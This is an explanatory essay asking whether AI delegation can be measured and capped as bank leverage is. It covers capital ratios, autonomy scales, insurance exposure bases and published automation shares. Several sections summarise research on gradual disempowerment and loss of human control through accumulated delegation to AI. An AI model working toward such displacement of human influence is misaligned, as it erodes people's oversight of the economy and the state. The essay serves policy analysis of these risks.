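# Finding a common unit for exposure to AI delegation: can it be measured and capped like bank leverage?

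## How bank rules reduce different risks to one number

Bank capital rules limit the risk a bank can carry by setting how much of its funding must come from its owners rather than from depositors and lenders. Regulators can express this limit as a handful of percentages because a bank's assets, its losses and its owners' stake are all amounts of money. Some researchers now want to measure and limit AI delegation, which means letting an AI system make decisions or carry out tasks that a person would otherwise handle, but there is no agreed unit for it. The easiest way to see what such a unit would have to do is to work through the numbers for a small bank.

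### A bank with assets of 100

A bank lends out most of the money it takes in as deposits. Its assets are its loans, securities and cash, and its liabilities are the money it owes, mostly to depositors. The difference between the two is its capital, the part of its funding that belongs to the owners. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a primer for the US Congress, explains why capital takes losses first. When a borrower defaults, the loan loses value but the bank still owes its depositors the same amount, so its capital falls by the full loss.

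Suppose a bank holds 10 in cash, 60 in mortgages and 30 in loans to companies, all in millions of dollars. Depositors have supplied 95 of the 100 and the owners 5, so its capital is 5. Its leverage ratio is capital divided by total exposure, with no allowance for how risky each asset is:

5 ÷ 100 = 5%

At a leverage ratio of 5%, a bank's assets can lose a twentieth of their value before the owners' stake is gone. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body whose agreements many national bank rules follow, requires a ratio of at least 3% at all times. The general US minimum is 4%. The committee's *Leverage ratio* standard generally bases exposure on gross accounting values. A bank may not reduce the figure by counting collateral, such as the house behind a mortgage, or by subtracting what it owes from what others owe it.

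The leverage ratio counts a dollar in the vault the same as a dollar lent to a struggling restaurant. Regulators therefore calculate a second ratio, scaling each exposure up or down by a risk weight, a percentage based on its assumed riskiness, before adding the exposures together. With illustrative weights of 0% for cash, 35% for mortgages and 100% for company loans, the bank's assets of 100 become weighted assets of 51, and its ratio is 5 ÷ 51, or 9.8%.

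| | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount | Amount after a loss of 3 | Weighted amount after the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 0% | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Mortgages | 60 | 35% | 21 | 60 | 21 |
| Company loans | 30 | 100% | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Total assets | 100 | | 51 | 97 | 48 |
| Capital | 5 | | | 2 | |
| Capital ÷ assets | 5% | | 9.8% | 2.1% | 4.2% |

Regulators choose the weights and keep revising them. The 35% comes from an earlier version of the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, which gave every qualifying home loan the same weight. The current version sets weights from 20% to 70% for ordinary home loans, depending on the size of the loan relative to the value of the property. In the United States most such mortgages carry 50%, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) describes a March 2026 proposal to replace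 that figure with a similar sliding scale. At 50%, the invented bank's weighted assets are 60 and its ratio drops to 8.3%. If every borrower owed more than the house was worth, the current Basel weight of 70% would bring the ratio down to 6.9%, below the 8% minimum for total capital set by the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*.

Now a few companies go bankrupt, and loans of 3 turn out to be worthless. Assets fall to 97. The bank still owes its depositors 95, so capital falls to 2. The loss has wiped out 3% of the assets and 60% of the capital. The leverage ratio is now 2 ÷ 97, about 2.1%, which is below the Basel minimum of 3%.

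US regulators class a bank with a leverage ratio below 3% as "significantly undercapitalized". According to the Congressional Research Service, such a bank may not pay dividends, faces restrictions on its growth, and must send its regulator a plan for restoring its capital. The owners could bring the ratio back to 3% by putting in a little under 1 in new money. If they cannot, the bank has to shrink. Capital of 2 supports assets of only about 67, so the bank would have to sell about 30 of its assets and use the proceeds to repay depositors. When many banks sell at once, they push down the prices of the assets they are selling, which causes further losses. The Basel Committee says one purpose of the leverage ratio is to prevent this kind of destabilising sell-off.

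Regulators keep both ratios because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Suppose the bank lends out its 10 in cash to more companies. Its leverage ratio stays at 5%, but its weighted assets rise from 51 to 61 and its risk-weighted ratio falls to 8.2%. Without weights, a bank could replace safe assets with riskier loans in this way without needing more capital. But weights can be wrong, which gives banks a reason to hold assets whose risk regulators have underestimated. Before 2008, the Congressional Research Service recounts, banks held highly rated mortgage-backed securities partly because these promised a better return than other assets with the same weight. The securities then suffered unexpectedly large losses. The leverage ratio is a backstop against such mistakes and, to a small extent, against variation in the weights that large banks calculate with their own models.

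In 2024 the backstop, in the form of a stricter US leverage ratio, rather than the risk-weighted ratio, was the tightest constraint on five of the eight largest US banking groups. Regulators argued that this discouraged safe, low-return business such as dealing in government bonds, and they lowered the requirement in 2025. But lower capital could make those banks more likely to fail. After forty years of practice, it is still unsettled how much to rely on a crude measure rather than a refined one, even though banks' exposures are already in dollars.

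### What the money is doing

Bank regulators can add exposures as different as a mortgage and a credit line to a shipping company by weighting each one for risk. The Basel rules for weighted assets also count commitments to lend that the customer has not yet drawn on, usually at 40% of their size. An unused credit line of 10 therefore counts as an exposure of 4, to which the regulator then applies the customer's risk weight.

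Because exposures can be added into one total, very different banks can be compared. A bank fifty times the size of the invented small lender, with most of its assets in bonds and a leverage ratio of 3.5%, has less capital relative to its exposures than the small lender at 5%. A reader can see this without knowing anything about bonds. Making banks comparable across borders was an early aim of the system. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), the first Basel accord, set out common risk weights and a target ratio for that purpose.

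Money can also measure both a bank's losses and the capital that absorbs them. When the bank lost 3, it subtracted 3 from its capital, and the remainder was available for the next loss. Many useful units cannot be used this way. Vehicle-kilometres, for example, can be added up across a country and used to compare regions fairly, but a crash does not use up a stock of kilometres that somebody had set aside.

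These numbers still depend on judgment. An accountant estimates what a doubtful loan is worth, and a committee picks the 35%. But the estimates are in dollars, so the size of an error can be measured eventually, when borrowers pay or fail to pay.

The 3% minimum acts as both a cap and a buffer. A cap is an upper limit that a regulator sets on a measured quantity. Under the 3% rule, a bank with capital of 5 may have an exposure of at most 5 ÷ 0.03, or about 167. A buffer is a reserve that absorbs losses, and the same rule requires a bank with an exposure of 100 to have capital of at least 3. In banking, a single inequality sets both, but either can exist without the other. For example, a speed limit is a cap that sets aside no money for accidents, and a town's emergency fund is a buffer that restricts nobody.

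The Basel Committee adds a "capital conservation buffer" of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets on top of the risk-weighted minimums. Banks are meant to build it up in good times and draw it down as losses arrive. A bank that has drawn on the buffer keeps lending as normal but must retain part of its earnings instead of paying them out. The invented bank would face this restriction even before its loss. If all its capital is common equity, it needs 10.5% to cover the 8% minimum and the full buffer. It has 9.8%, so it would have to retain 60% of its earnings.

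To cap AI delegation, a regulator would need a quantity to measure and a limit on it. To require a buffer like bank capital, the regulator would also need some reserve that failures of AI systems draw down, and some critics hold that AI has no equivalent of capital.

### Why anyone wants to limit AI delegation

A firm that lets software approve refunds or choose suppliers usually does so for ordinary reasons, such as cost and speed, and the usual worry is that the software will make mistakes. That worry calls for testing the software, but it gives no obvious reason to care about the total amount a society has delegated. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers such a reason, arguing that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system ever seizing power.

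Kulveit and colleagues start from the view that these large systems serve human interests tolerably well today, but not automatically. People steer the systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than it appears to. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages as customers whom firms have to please. If AI systems did most of the work, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and what people want would have less influence on what the economy produces.

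The paper makes a similar argument about the other two systems. Until now, harmful ideas have been limited because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens once AI systems can produce and spread ideas without human followers. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. The paper cites "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income, as an example of how governments that depend less on their citizens can become less answerable to them.

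Trouble in one system can then spread to the others. Suppose a state taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income to make up for lost wages. Citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes, so replacing their wages has weakened their influence over the government. In the end state Kulveit and colleagues describe, people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. They count a permanent loss of that kind as an existential catastrophe.

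Competition drives delegation to AI, because a company that insists on strict human oversight may lose ground to one that does not, and countries face much the same pressure. Each delegation can therefore be reasonable, and each AI system can do what its owner asked, while the combined result is still harmful. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes an accumulation of local and often rational delegations. The main likeness to bank leverage is that a banker can defend each loan on its merits, while the danger lies in the total relative to the bank's capital.

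The argument depends mostly on the claim that institutions serve people largely because they need them. The evidence for this claim is historical and indirect, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that the effect is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen it absent. They also describe a milder outcome than poverty, in which people stay rich through ownership of capital or public payments but have less and less influence on economic decisions.

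*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious about the causal chain. It describes a gradual path that runs through delegation, but says that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. It calls disempowerment "permanent" only when people have lost both their influence and any realistic way to regain it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots in practice, distinguishes the disempowerment that can occur in particular situations of use from the more permanent, structural kind in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, though it suggests how the first might contribute to the second.

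If the cautious reading is right, heavy delegation also resembles high leverage in that things can go badly but might not. A country might delegate heavily for years without harm, as a bank can operate for years with a leverage ratio of 3%. The possibility of harm is still a reason to measure how much a country delegates.

### Indicators, but no unit

Kulveit and colleagues want it measured. They propose indicators for each of the three systems and call for similar ones in narrower fields such as research and education. The table gives most of their list. The right-hand column, which is not theirs, shows roughly what someone compiling each indicator would have to count.

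| System | Proposed indicator | What one would count |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, as a category apart from labour and capital | Percentage of output |
| Economy | Fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Decisions |
| Economy | Scale of unsupervised AI spending | Money |
| Economy | Distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Money |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content created mainly by AI rather than people | Works, or hours of attention |
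| Culture | Prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI | People, plus some scale of depth |
| State | Complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still follow it | A readability score |
| State | Role of AI in courts, policy-making and security forces | No obvious unit |
| State | Effectiveness of traditional democratic mechanisms | No obvious unit |

They would also track how the systems affect one another, for instance by following AI's role in lobbying. Some of these figures look obtainable, but others first need a definition, such as what makes a corporate decision "major". The proposal includes no method for combining the figures and no common unit for adding them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but only as conceptual shorthand. The value depends on the assessment chosen and does not show how influence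 is spread among people.

They also have no counterpart to the 3%. *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves as questions for research where the tipping points lie, beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and how to tell AI that extends what people can do from AI that displaces them. An indicator such as AI's share of GDP would rise in both cases.

The paper discusses limits such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI ownership of assets, and progressive taxes on revenue that AI generates. It describes these as likely to serve "mostly as stopgaps", though perhaps important ones on the way to a more lasting solution. The more value such limits give up, the more a company gains by evading them, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind countries that do not. Bankers have the same motive to evade capital rules, but bank supervisors at least have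 a number to check.

If AI's share of GDP rose by two percentage points next year while new laws became easier for an ordinary reader to follow, one indicator would move toward disempowerment and the other away from it. Without a way to convert them to a common unit, nobody could say whether the country's exposure had gone up or down.

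## What the unit must measure, and the tests it must pass

A unit for AI delegation would have to measure delegation exposure, meaning how much an organisation, a sector or an economy has handed to AI, weighted by what is at stake, because the amount handed over doesn't by itself show how much harm could follow. Anyone worried about gradual disempowerment will also want to know how hard it would be to take the work back.

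A simple count of delegated decisions would rate a shop that lets AI pick its background music as far more exposed than a power company that lets AI choose which lines to shut off in a storm. The shop has handed over every choice of music, but not much can go wrong, and the staff could pick the music again tomorrow. The power company may hand over only a dozen decisions a year, but each could leave a city without electricity, and after ten years the company may employ nobody who knows how to make them.

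*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, separates the autonomy a request grants from the criticality of the task, or how severe the consequences of failure would be. It also considers whether anyone can undo the effects. For example, a person can delete a draft email but cannot recall a sent one. Reversibility should count as part of harm, because a mistake that someone can undo usually does less harm.

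Taking back the delegation itself is different from reversing a single decision. A lender might correct one wrongly refused loan in an afternoon and still be unable to go back to human loan officers. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, requires that a team be able to reassign any delegated task to a person "without friction or stigma". Its stated reason is that organisations under pressure to be productive tend to ratchet delegation upward.

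*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes a way to measure part of this difficulty. To find the "human cognitive drift rate", an employer tests its staff without AI at two dates and divides the change in their scores by the time between. If loan officers judge 80 of 100 test applications correctly, and 74 two years later, the rate is (74 − 80) ÷ 2, or −3 points a year. The paper also defines a dependency ratio, the AI's performance alone divided by the performance of person and AI together. This ratio exceeds 1 whenever the pair does worse than the AI would alone, so it can't be read as the AI's share of the work. Di Santi and Florida have tried both measures only in a simulation. The drift rate looks more useful for a regulator, but it covers only skill, and an organisation that wants to take work back from AI also needs enough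 people.

### Three invented organisations

The figures below are fictional. They describe a social media platform that removes posts, a lender that decides on loan applications, and a hospital that decides on treatments.

| | Platform | Lender | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 100 million content removals | 200,000 loans | 50,000 treatment decisions |
| AI-alone share | 98% | 70% | 10% |
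| Value at stake per decision | $1 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Compute per AI decision | 10¹⁰ FLOP | 10⁹ FLOP | 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| Later human review of AI decisions | 0.5%, at 1 minute each | 5%, at 10 minutes each | 100%, at 30 seconds each |
| Yearly revenue | $400 million | $300 million | $600 million |

An AI-alone decision is one that takes effect without a person approving it first. The hospital's AI-alone decisions meet this definition even though someone looks at each one for 30 seconds afterwards. The value at stake is a rough dollar figure for what one wrong decision puts at risk. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) involved, and one AI decision at the hospital takes a million times as many as one at the lender.

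The table also gives a rough idea of how many staff it would take to bring the work back to humans. At one minute each, the platform's 98 million AI-alone removals would take about 1.6 million hours a year, or about 900 full-time moderators working 1,800 hours each. The lender could handle its 140,000 AI-alone loans with 13 officers at ten minutes a loan. Both staffing numbers are too low because they use the time it takes to review a decision, and making one from scratch takes longer.

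Without AI, the platform would probably remove fewer posts rather than hire 900 people. Some of its 98 million removals are therefore decisions that no person would otherwise have made, so strictly speaking nobody delegated them. Breunig, in *Plotting the Tasks Users Delegate to AI is Key for Product Planning*, suggests tracking both how often people use AI and the share of all their tasks they use it for. His model is online shopping, where if people bought online more often but the online share of all their purchases stayed the same, they would be buying more overall, not just moving existing purchases online. A regulator cannot observe what the platform would have done without AI, so any workable measure will have to count the decisions AI makes, whether or not a person would otherwise have made them.

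### Degrees of involvement

AI can take part in a decision without making it. Suppose someone applies to the lender for a loan. The AI might inform a loan officer by summarising the applicant's payment history. It might recommend a refusal, which the officer can accept or reject. It might act unless vetoed, sending the refusal at five o'clock if no officer has stopped it. Or it might act alone and send the refusal at once.

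Engineers have numbered steps like these for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) gives a version in which a person makes and carries out every decision at level 1, and the computer acts on its own at level 10 and tells the person only if it decides to.

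In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use five levels of autonomy, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can choose any of the five levels for the same model and tools. In their example, a user asks an agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms once the user opens a browser. When the user is a consultant, the agent draws up the research plan and asks for comments.

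The power of a firm's model therefore doesn't show how much the firm has delegated to it. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, describes one model put to three uses. The model drafts internal research summaries, recommends credit decisions to a human underwriter, and makes payments, with different authority in each use.

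The same level number can mean different things on these scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several. On one, level 3 means that the person and the AI work as equals, while on the scale of Feng and colleagues it means that the AI leads and consults the person. The EU's AI Act, quoted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), is even less precise. It covers systems with "varying degrees of autonomy" and defines autonomy only as some independence from human involvement.

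An "AI-alone decision" is one that takes effect without human approval, even if a person could have vetoed it. A refusal therefore counts if it goes out because no officer stopped it, but not if the AI recommended it and an officer signed it, even if that officer signs everything.

### When a score is already a decision

A German case suggests that this line may be too generous to the lender. EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. The agency told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the weighting as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made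 the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is too low. It also reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would create a loophole. SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the court's first chance to interpret the rule on automated decisions.

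The judges were protecting individual applicants, but their reasoning would also change the count of decisions made by AI. Loan officers at the invented lender approve or refuse 60,000 loans a year themselves. If they nearly always follow the AI's score, the AI effectively decides close to 200,000 loans a year, not 140,000.

The narrower definition still has a practical advantage, because an auditor can check in a log whether a person approved a loan before it took effect. It is much harder to establish how strongly the officer relied on the score. An officer who agrees with the score 97% of the time may be rubber-stamping, or the score may be good. The court did not have to draw this distinction precisely and attached no percentage to "strongly", but a regulator who wanted to count such cases would need one. The count of AI-alone decisions is best treated as a minimum and read alongside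 evidence of how much people still check.

### Seven tests

Insurers have argued over a similar choice of unit since at least the 1920s. They charge premiums on an exposure base, a quantity that stands in for the risk they take on. The base for workplace injuries is usually payroll, and the base for private cars is the car-year, which is one car insured for one year.

The base is only a stand-in because nobody can observe the real exposure. Bouska (1989), in *Exposure Bases Revisited*, points out that a car is very likely to be in a collision on a crowded street with a drunk driver, but has almost no chance of one in a secure garage. The insurer counts the same amount of car-time in both cases and uses other factors, such as the driver's age and record, to adjust the price. Werner and Modlin's actuarial textbook, *Ratemaking*, gives three criteria for a good base. Expected losses should rise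 in direct proportion to it, insurers should be able to measure it easily and cheaply, and the choice should take account of any base the industry already uses.

The seven tests below combine these criteria with what money does for bank regulators.

| Test | What the unit has to do | Nearest rule in insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Auditable | An outsider can check the figure against records | The base is objective and cheap to verify |
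| Additive | Exposures of 2 and 3 make 5 | Two units carry twice the expected loss of one |
| Comparable across sectors | A given amount means the same in a hospital as at a lender | None: each kind of insurance has its own base |
| Related to potential harm | The figure rises when more could go wrong | The base is proportional to expected loss |
| Stable as technology gets cheaper | The figure holds still if only the price or efficiency of AI changes | The base follows changes in exposure |
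| Hard to game | Relabelling or reorganising does not lower the figure | Neither the customer nor the underwriter can manipulate the base |
| Controllable | Someone can be told to reduce it, and is able to | None: insurers charge for exposure and need not cap it |

Insurers have found that the tests can conflict. Werner and Modlin note that the most accurate base for a manufacturer's product liability would be the number of products in use. Most manufacturers cannot track that, so insurers use gross sales. Sales work well for cups of coffee but less well for lawnmowers, which can injure people for years after they are sold. Here insurers chose a number they could check over one that tracked the harm better, and an AI regulator may often have to do the same.

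Car insurers have traditionally preferred car-years to miles because miles are easier to game. A driver who has to estimate next year's mileage has an incentive to guess low. Devices that record actual driving may change this, as they already have for some long-haul trucking firms. Logs of AI activity could also make gaming harder, if firms cannot choose what goes into them. Certavixx Technologies, which has its own classification scheme to promote, warns that a firm could escape the rules for agents by calling a system that takes actions a "workflow tool" or a "copilot". The SCHUFA judges worried about a similar loophole.

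The test about cheaper technology has a close parallel in the use of payroll to price workers' compensation insurance. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001), a textbook chapter, prefers payroll to the number of employees because benefits for injured workers depend on wages, so the base rises with the insurer's costs. But medical bills do not depend on wages in the same way, so firms with well-paid union workers were arguably paying too much for medical cover. In the 1980s these firms pressed for a switch to hours worked. Insurers kept payroll, partly because they feared the transition, and adjusted other parts of the formula. A measure of AI delegation based on spending would have a worse problem, because if AI became ten times cheaper and a firm delegated the same work, its measured exposure would fall by 90%.

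The row on comparing sectors shows how much harder the AI problem is. Bouska lists bases as different as occupied beds for hospitals, passenger-miles for aircraft liability and the number of tanks for leaks from underground storage. An insurer can still add up its whole business, because it multiplies each base by an expected loss per unit:

units of exposure × expected loss per unit = expected losses

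Insurers can add hospital beds and cars together without a common unit because they have a good enough record of claims to convert both into money. At invented rates of $5,000 per bed and $600 per car-year, 200 beds and 1,000 car-years come to $1 million plus $600,000, or $1.6 million. Some AI failures will leave a similar record of losses, for instance when a lender writes off a bad loan. The slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe produces no claims, so nobody could calculate a rate for it.

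Adding up exposures also assumes that they are reasonably independent. Two houses in different towns carry about twice the expected loss of one, and they are unlikely to burn down on the same night. If two hospitals use the same AI model, the expected loss still doubles, but one fault can hit both, so they are far more likely to fail together than if their failures were independent.

A cap also needs somebody who can obey it. A bank's managers can meet a leverage cap by selling loans, but no single firm or official can bring down AI's share of GDP. The right person is easier to find inside a company. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from MIT CISR, a business research centre, describes the telecoms company One New Zealand, which had more than fifty AI agents running in early 2026. The company deploys an agent only if a named business owner is accountable for what it does, and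 a regulator could tell that owner to cut back.

AI delegation has no established measure, so the criterion about existing practice does not apply until someone adopts one. Insurers rarely change their exposure base, partly because a new one can make the old records useless.

### Averaging autonomy levels

If a regulator used the autonomy scales to give each AI system a level, averaged the levels across a firm and capped the average, the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers for the levels.

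Suppose two firms each have three AI systems, rated on a three-level scale. Firm A has all three at the middle level. Firm B has two at the lowest level and one at the highest.

| | Mean with levels labelled 1, 2, 3 | Mean with levels labelled 1, 2, 10 | Median level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | (2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 3 = 2 | (2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 3 = 2 | Middle |
| Firm B | (1 + 1 + 3) ÷ 3 = 1.67 | (1 + 1 + 10) ÷ 3 = 4 | Lowest |

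Firm A has delegated more under the first set of labels and firm B under the second, though neither firm has changed. Both sets put the levels in the same order, and since the levels only rank delegation, there are no grounds for choosing one set over the other. If the regulator capped the mean at 3, whether firm B was in breach would depend on the labels.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) explained the general problem in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, which sorts scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. On a nominal scale, such as football shirt numbers, the numbers are only names and can be swapped freely. An ordinal scale gives a ranking, so any change that keeps the order is allowed. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, runs from 1 to 10, but a mineral at 10 is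 not twice as hard as one at 5.

An interval scale also has equal steps. Celsius is an interval scale, so a mean temperature makes sense, but 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30 because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as weight in kilograms, has a true zero as well, which is what makes "twice as much" meaningful. A cap on total exposure, or on exposure relative to a firm's size, needs a ratio scale.

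*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) summarises Stevens's argument as a rule that we should use only statistics whose results don't depend on which of several equally legitimate numberings we choose. The median passes this test because firm B's median system is at the lowest level however the levels are numbered. But the median would be the same if all three of firm B's systems were at the lowest level, so it doesn't reveal the one higher-level system, which a regulator would most want to know about.

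Statisticians have never fully accepted the rule. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that people who use Stevens's categories to choose statistical methods overlook long-standing criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself admitted that psychologists often got useful results from averaging ranks, and he saw little point in forbidding it. That seems fair for a researcher looking for patterns. A legal limit has to meet a higher standard, because a firm that is above the cap under one numbering and below it under another would have good reason to contest the penalty.

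A regulator could avoid the problem by replacing the labels with weights for how much each kind of decision exposes a firm, as bank regulators do with risk weights. If an AI-alone decision counts as 1 and a recommendation as 0.3, the regulator is claiming that a hundred recommendations expose a firm as much as thirty AI-alone decisions. The weighted numbers can be added, but someone has to justify the 0.3. Bank regulators can check their weights against loan losses, but there is hardly any comparable evidence for AI delegation yet.

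Ordinal levels are enough for limits that don't require adding levels together. A health regulator could bar any system above the middle level from changing a patient's drug dose, whatever the levels are called. Certavixx Technologies proposes similar red lines for banks, such as a ban on giving an AI system unrestricted access to customers' money, and a good record elsewhere could not offset a breach. Such rules restrict individual systems but don't limit total exposure.

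Counts do not have the labelling problem. Stevens regarded counting things like eggs, pennies and apples as the foremost ratio scale. A count of zero means AI made no decisions alone, and the lender's 140,000 AI-alone decisions are 28 times the hospital's 5,000. A cap needs no other arithmetic properties, but a count treats one deleted post as equal to one treatment decision.

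## Counting the share of decisions that AI makes

The simplest measure that uses counts divides the number of AI-alone decisions by the number of all decisions:

decision share = AI-alone decisions ÷ all decisions

At the invented lender, AI makes 140,000 of the 200,000 decisions, or 70%. Using a share lets a supervisor compare a large lender with a small one, but shares can't be added across lenders as counts can. The share also doesn't show growth, since a lender that doubles its business with the same mix of human and AI decisions still reports 70%. Anyone who uses the share therefore has to keep the two counts as well.

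To work out the share of its decisions that AI makes, an organisation starts by listing the types of decision it makes. At the lender, these might include approving an application, raising a credit limit and sending a late account to debt collectors. The organisation then defines what counts as one decision. If the lender refuses an applicant, then approves the loan a week later after receiving a missing payslip, that could count as one decision or two. The organisation's systems then log whether a person approved each decision before it took effect, and somebody adds up the results at the end of the year.

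Most of the difficulty is in choosing what goes on the list and what counts as one decision. The lender's 70% covers only loan applications. If the lender also lets AI reset the credit limits of 500,000 existing customers every month, putting those resets on the list adds 6 million AI-alone decisions a year. The share then rises to 6.14 million ÷ 6.2 million, or 99%, even though nothing about its lending has changed.

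### What existing series count

A few governments and companies already publish shares of this kind. The largest series comes from the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users why they have removed or restricted their content. These explanations, called "statements of reasons", have been collected in a public database since September 2023, according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*. By early September 2026, the Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed that 367 active platforms had filed 3.8 billion statements in 180 days, about 21 million a day. Of those decisions, 43% were fully automated.

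Platforms file a statement only when they restrict something, so the total leaves out posts that software checks and leaves up, which is presumably the most common moderation decision. Google Shopping alone files the large majority of statements, as Maynard reports in *DSA statements of reasons*, and nearly all of its statements concern product listings. In Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database*, a set of monthly totals, the 60 largest platforms account for about 99.97% of all statements. The 43% therefore depends heavily on how one shopping service handles its listings, and is a poor guide to how the other 366 platforms treat what people write.

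Germany has a much narrower series for its tax offices. The *Autofallquote* (roughly "automatic case rate") is the share of income tax assessments that computers complete without an official working on them. *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025), the German federal government's reply to a parliamentary question, gives the rate as 12.9% for 2022, 14.3% for 2023 and 16.7% for 2024. Taxpayers filed 81.1% of income tax returns electronically in 2024, so most returns reach the tax office as data and an official still handles them. The government publishes only the national rate because it needs the states' consent to release theirs, so outsiders can't compare tax offices between states.

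Upstart, a listed US company that runs a lending marketplace, has one of the highest shares reported by any firm. Upstart (2026) announced with its first-quarter results that more than 90% of loans were fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart". That wording does not rule out intervention by staff at a partner bank. The figure also excludes applicants who did not get a loan, and a refusal may matter more to the applicant than an approval. The share varies widely by product. In its *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, Upstart put the fully automated share of its home loans at only "more than one quarter".

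The AI company Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which describes how a sample of its own users work with its model, Claude. It sorts conversations into five types and groups them as either automation or augmentation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document. In a "feedback loop", the user asks for a piece of work and then for changes, such as making an email more casual. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* counts these two types as automation. The other three, in which users refine work with Claude, have it check something, or try to learn from it, count as augmentation.

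Anthropic (2026) reports that the automated share on Claude.ai, its chat service, rose from 41% in January 2025 to 49% in August and fell back to 45% in November. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) gives 44% for February 2026. In June, Anthropic gave no new headline share, explaining that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI because sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that Claude carries out as an agent.

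The automation share also depends on whether the calculation includes the few conversations that count as neither automation nor augmentation. Poleg, in *AI at Work*, excludes them, which raises the August 2025 share from 49% in Anthropic's own percentages to 49 ÷ (49 + 47), or 51%, and gives automation a majority. Poleg also warns against generalising from Claude's users to all workers or all AI systems.

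| Series | What counts as one | Latest share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU content moderation | One restriction of a user's content | 43% | 180 days to early September 2026 |
| German income tax | One tax assessment | 16.7% | 2024 |
| Upstart | One loan made | More than 90% | First quarter of 2026 |
| Claude.ai | One conversation | 44% | February 2026 |

Ranking these four figures would be a mistake because they count different things. The Claude.ai figure doesn't count decisions made by AI alone, since someone who asks for a translation usually reads it before deciding whether to send it. The other three count automation of any kind, whether or not the software is AI. A tax computer mostly applies rules that legislators wrote, and a platform's filter may only match uploads against a list of known images. A regulator of AI delegation would have to decide whether to count decisions made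 by such fixed rules before using any such series.

### Surveying the most important decisions

A plain count of decisions would be very misleading inside an AI company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet's figure that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Writing code involves a huge number of small choices, while a company decides only a few times a year to start a very large training run or release a new model. If AI made all of the small choices and none of the large ones, its share of the count would still be close to 100%.

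Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research. Metric 7 is a survey of AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as which research to prioritise, which training runs to start and whether to deploy a model. The company would run the survey for each such decision, and could also ask how closely people had overseen the AI's role. In effect, this gives every high-stakes decision a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0, so ten thousand bug fixes can't outweigh one release. A survey can also detect influence that doesn't appear in logs, such as when a model drafts the three options a committee chooses from.

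Someone first has to define which decisions are high-stakes, which Chan and colleagues list as future work. Answers about AI's role in each decision will also be subjective. If two researchers read the same AI summary before approving the same training run, one might call its role "minor" and the other "decisive", and an auditor would have no record to show who was right. With perhaps twenty such decisions a year, one changed answer moves the share by five percentage points.

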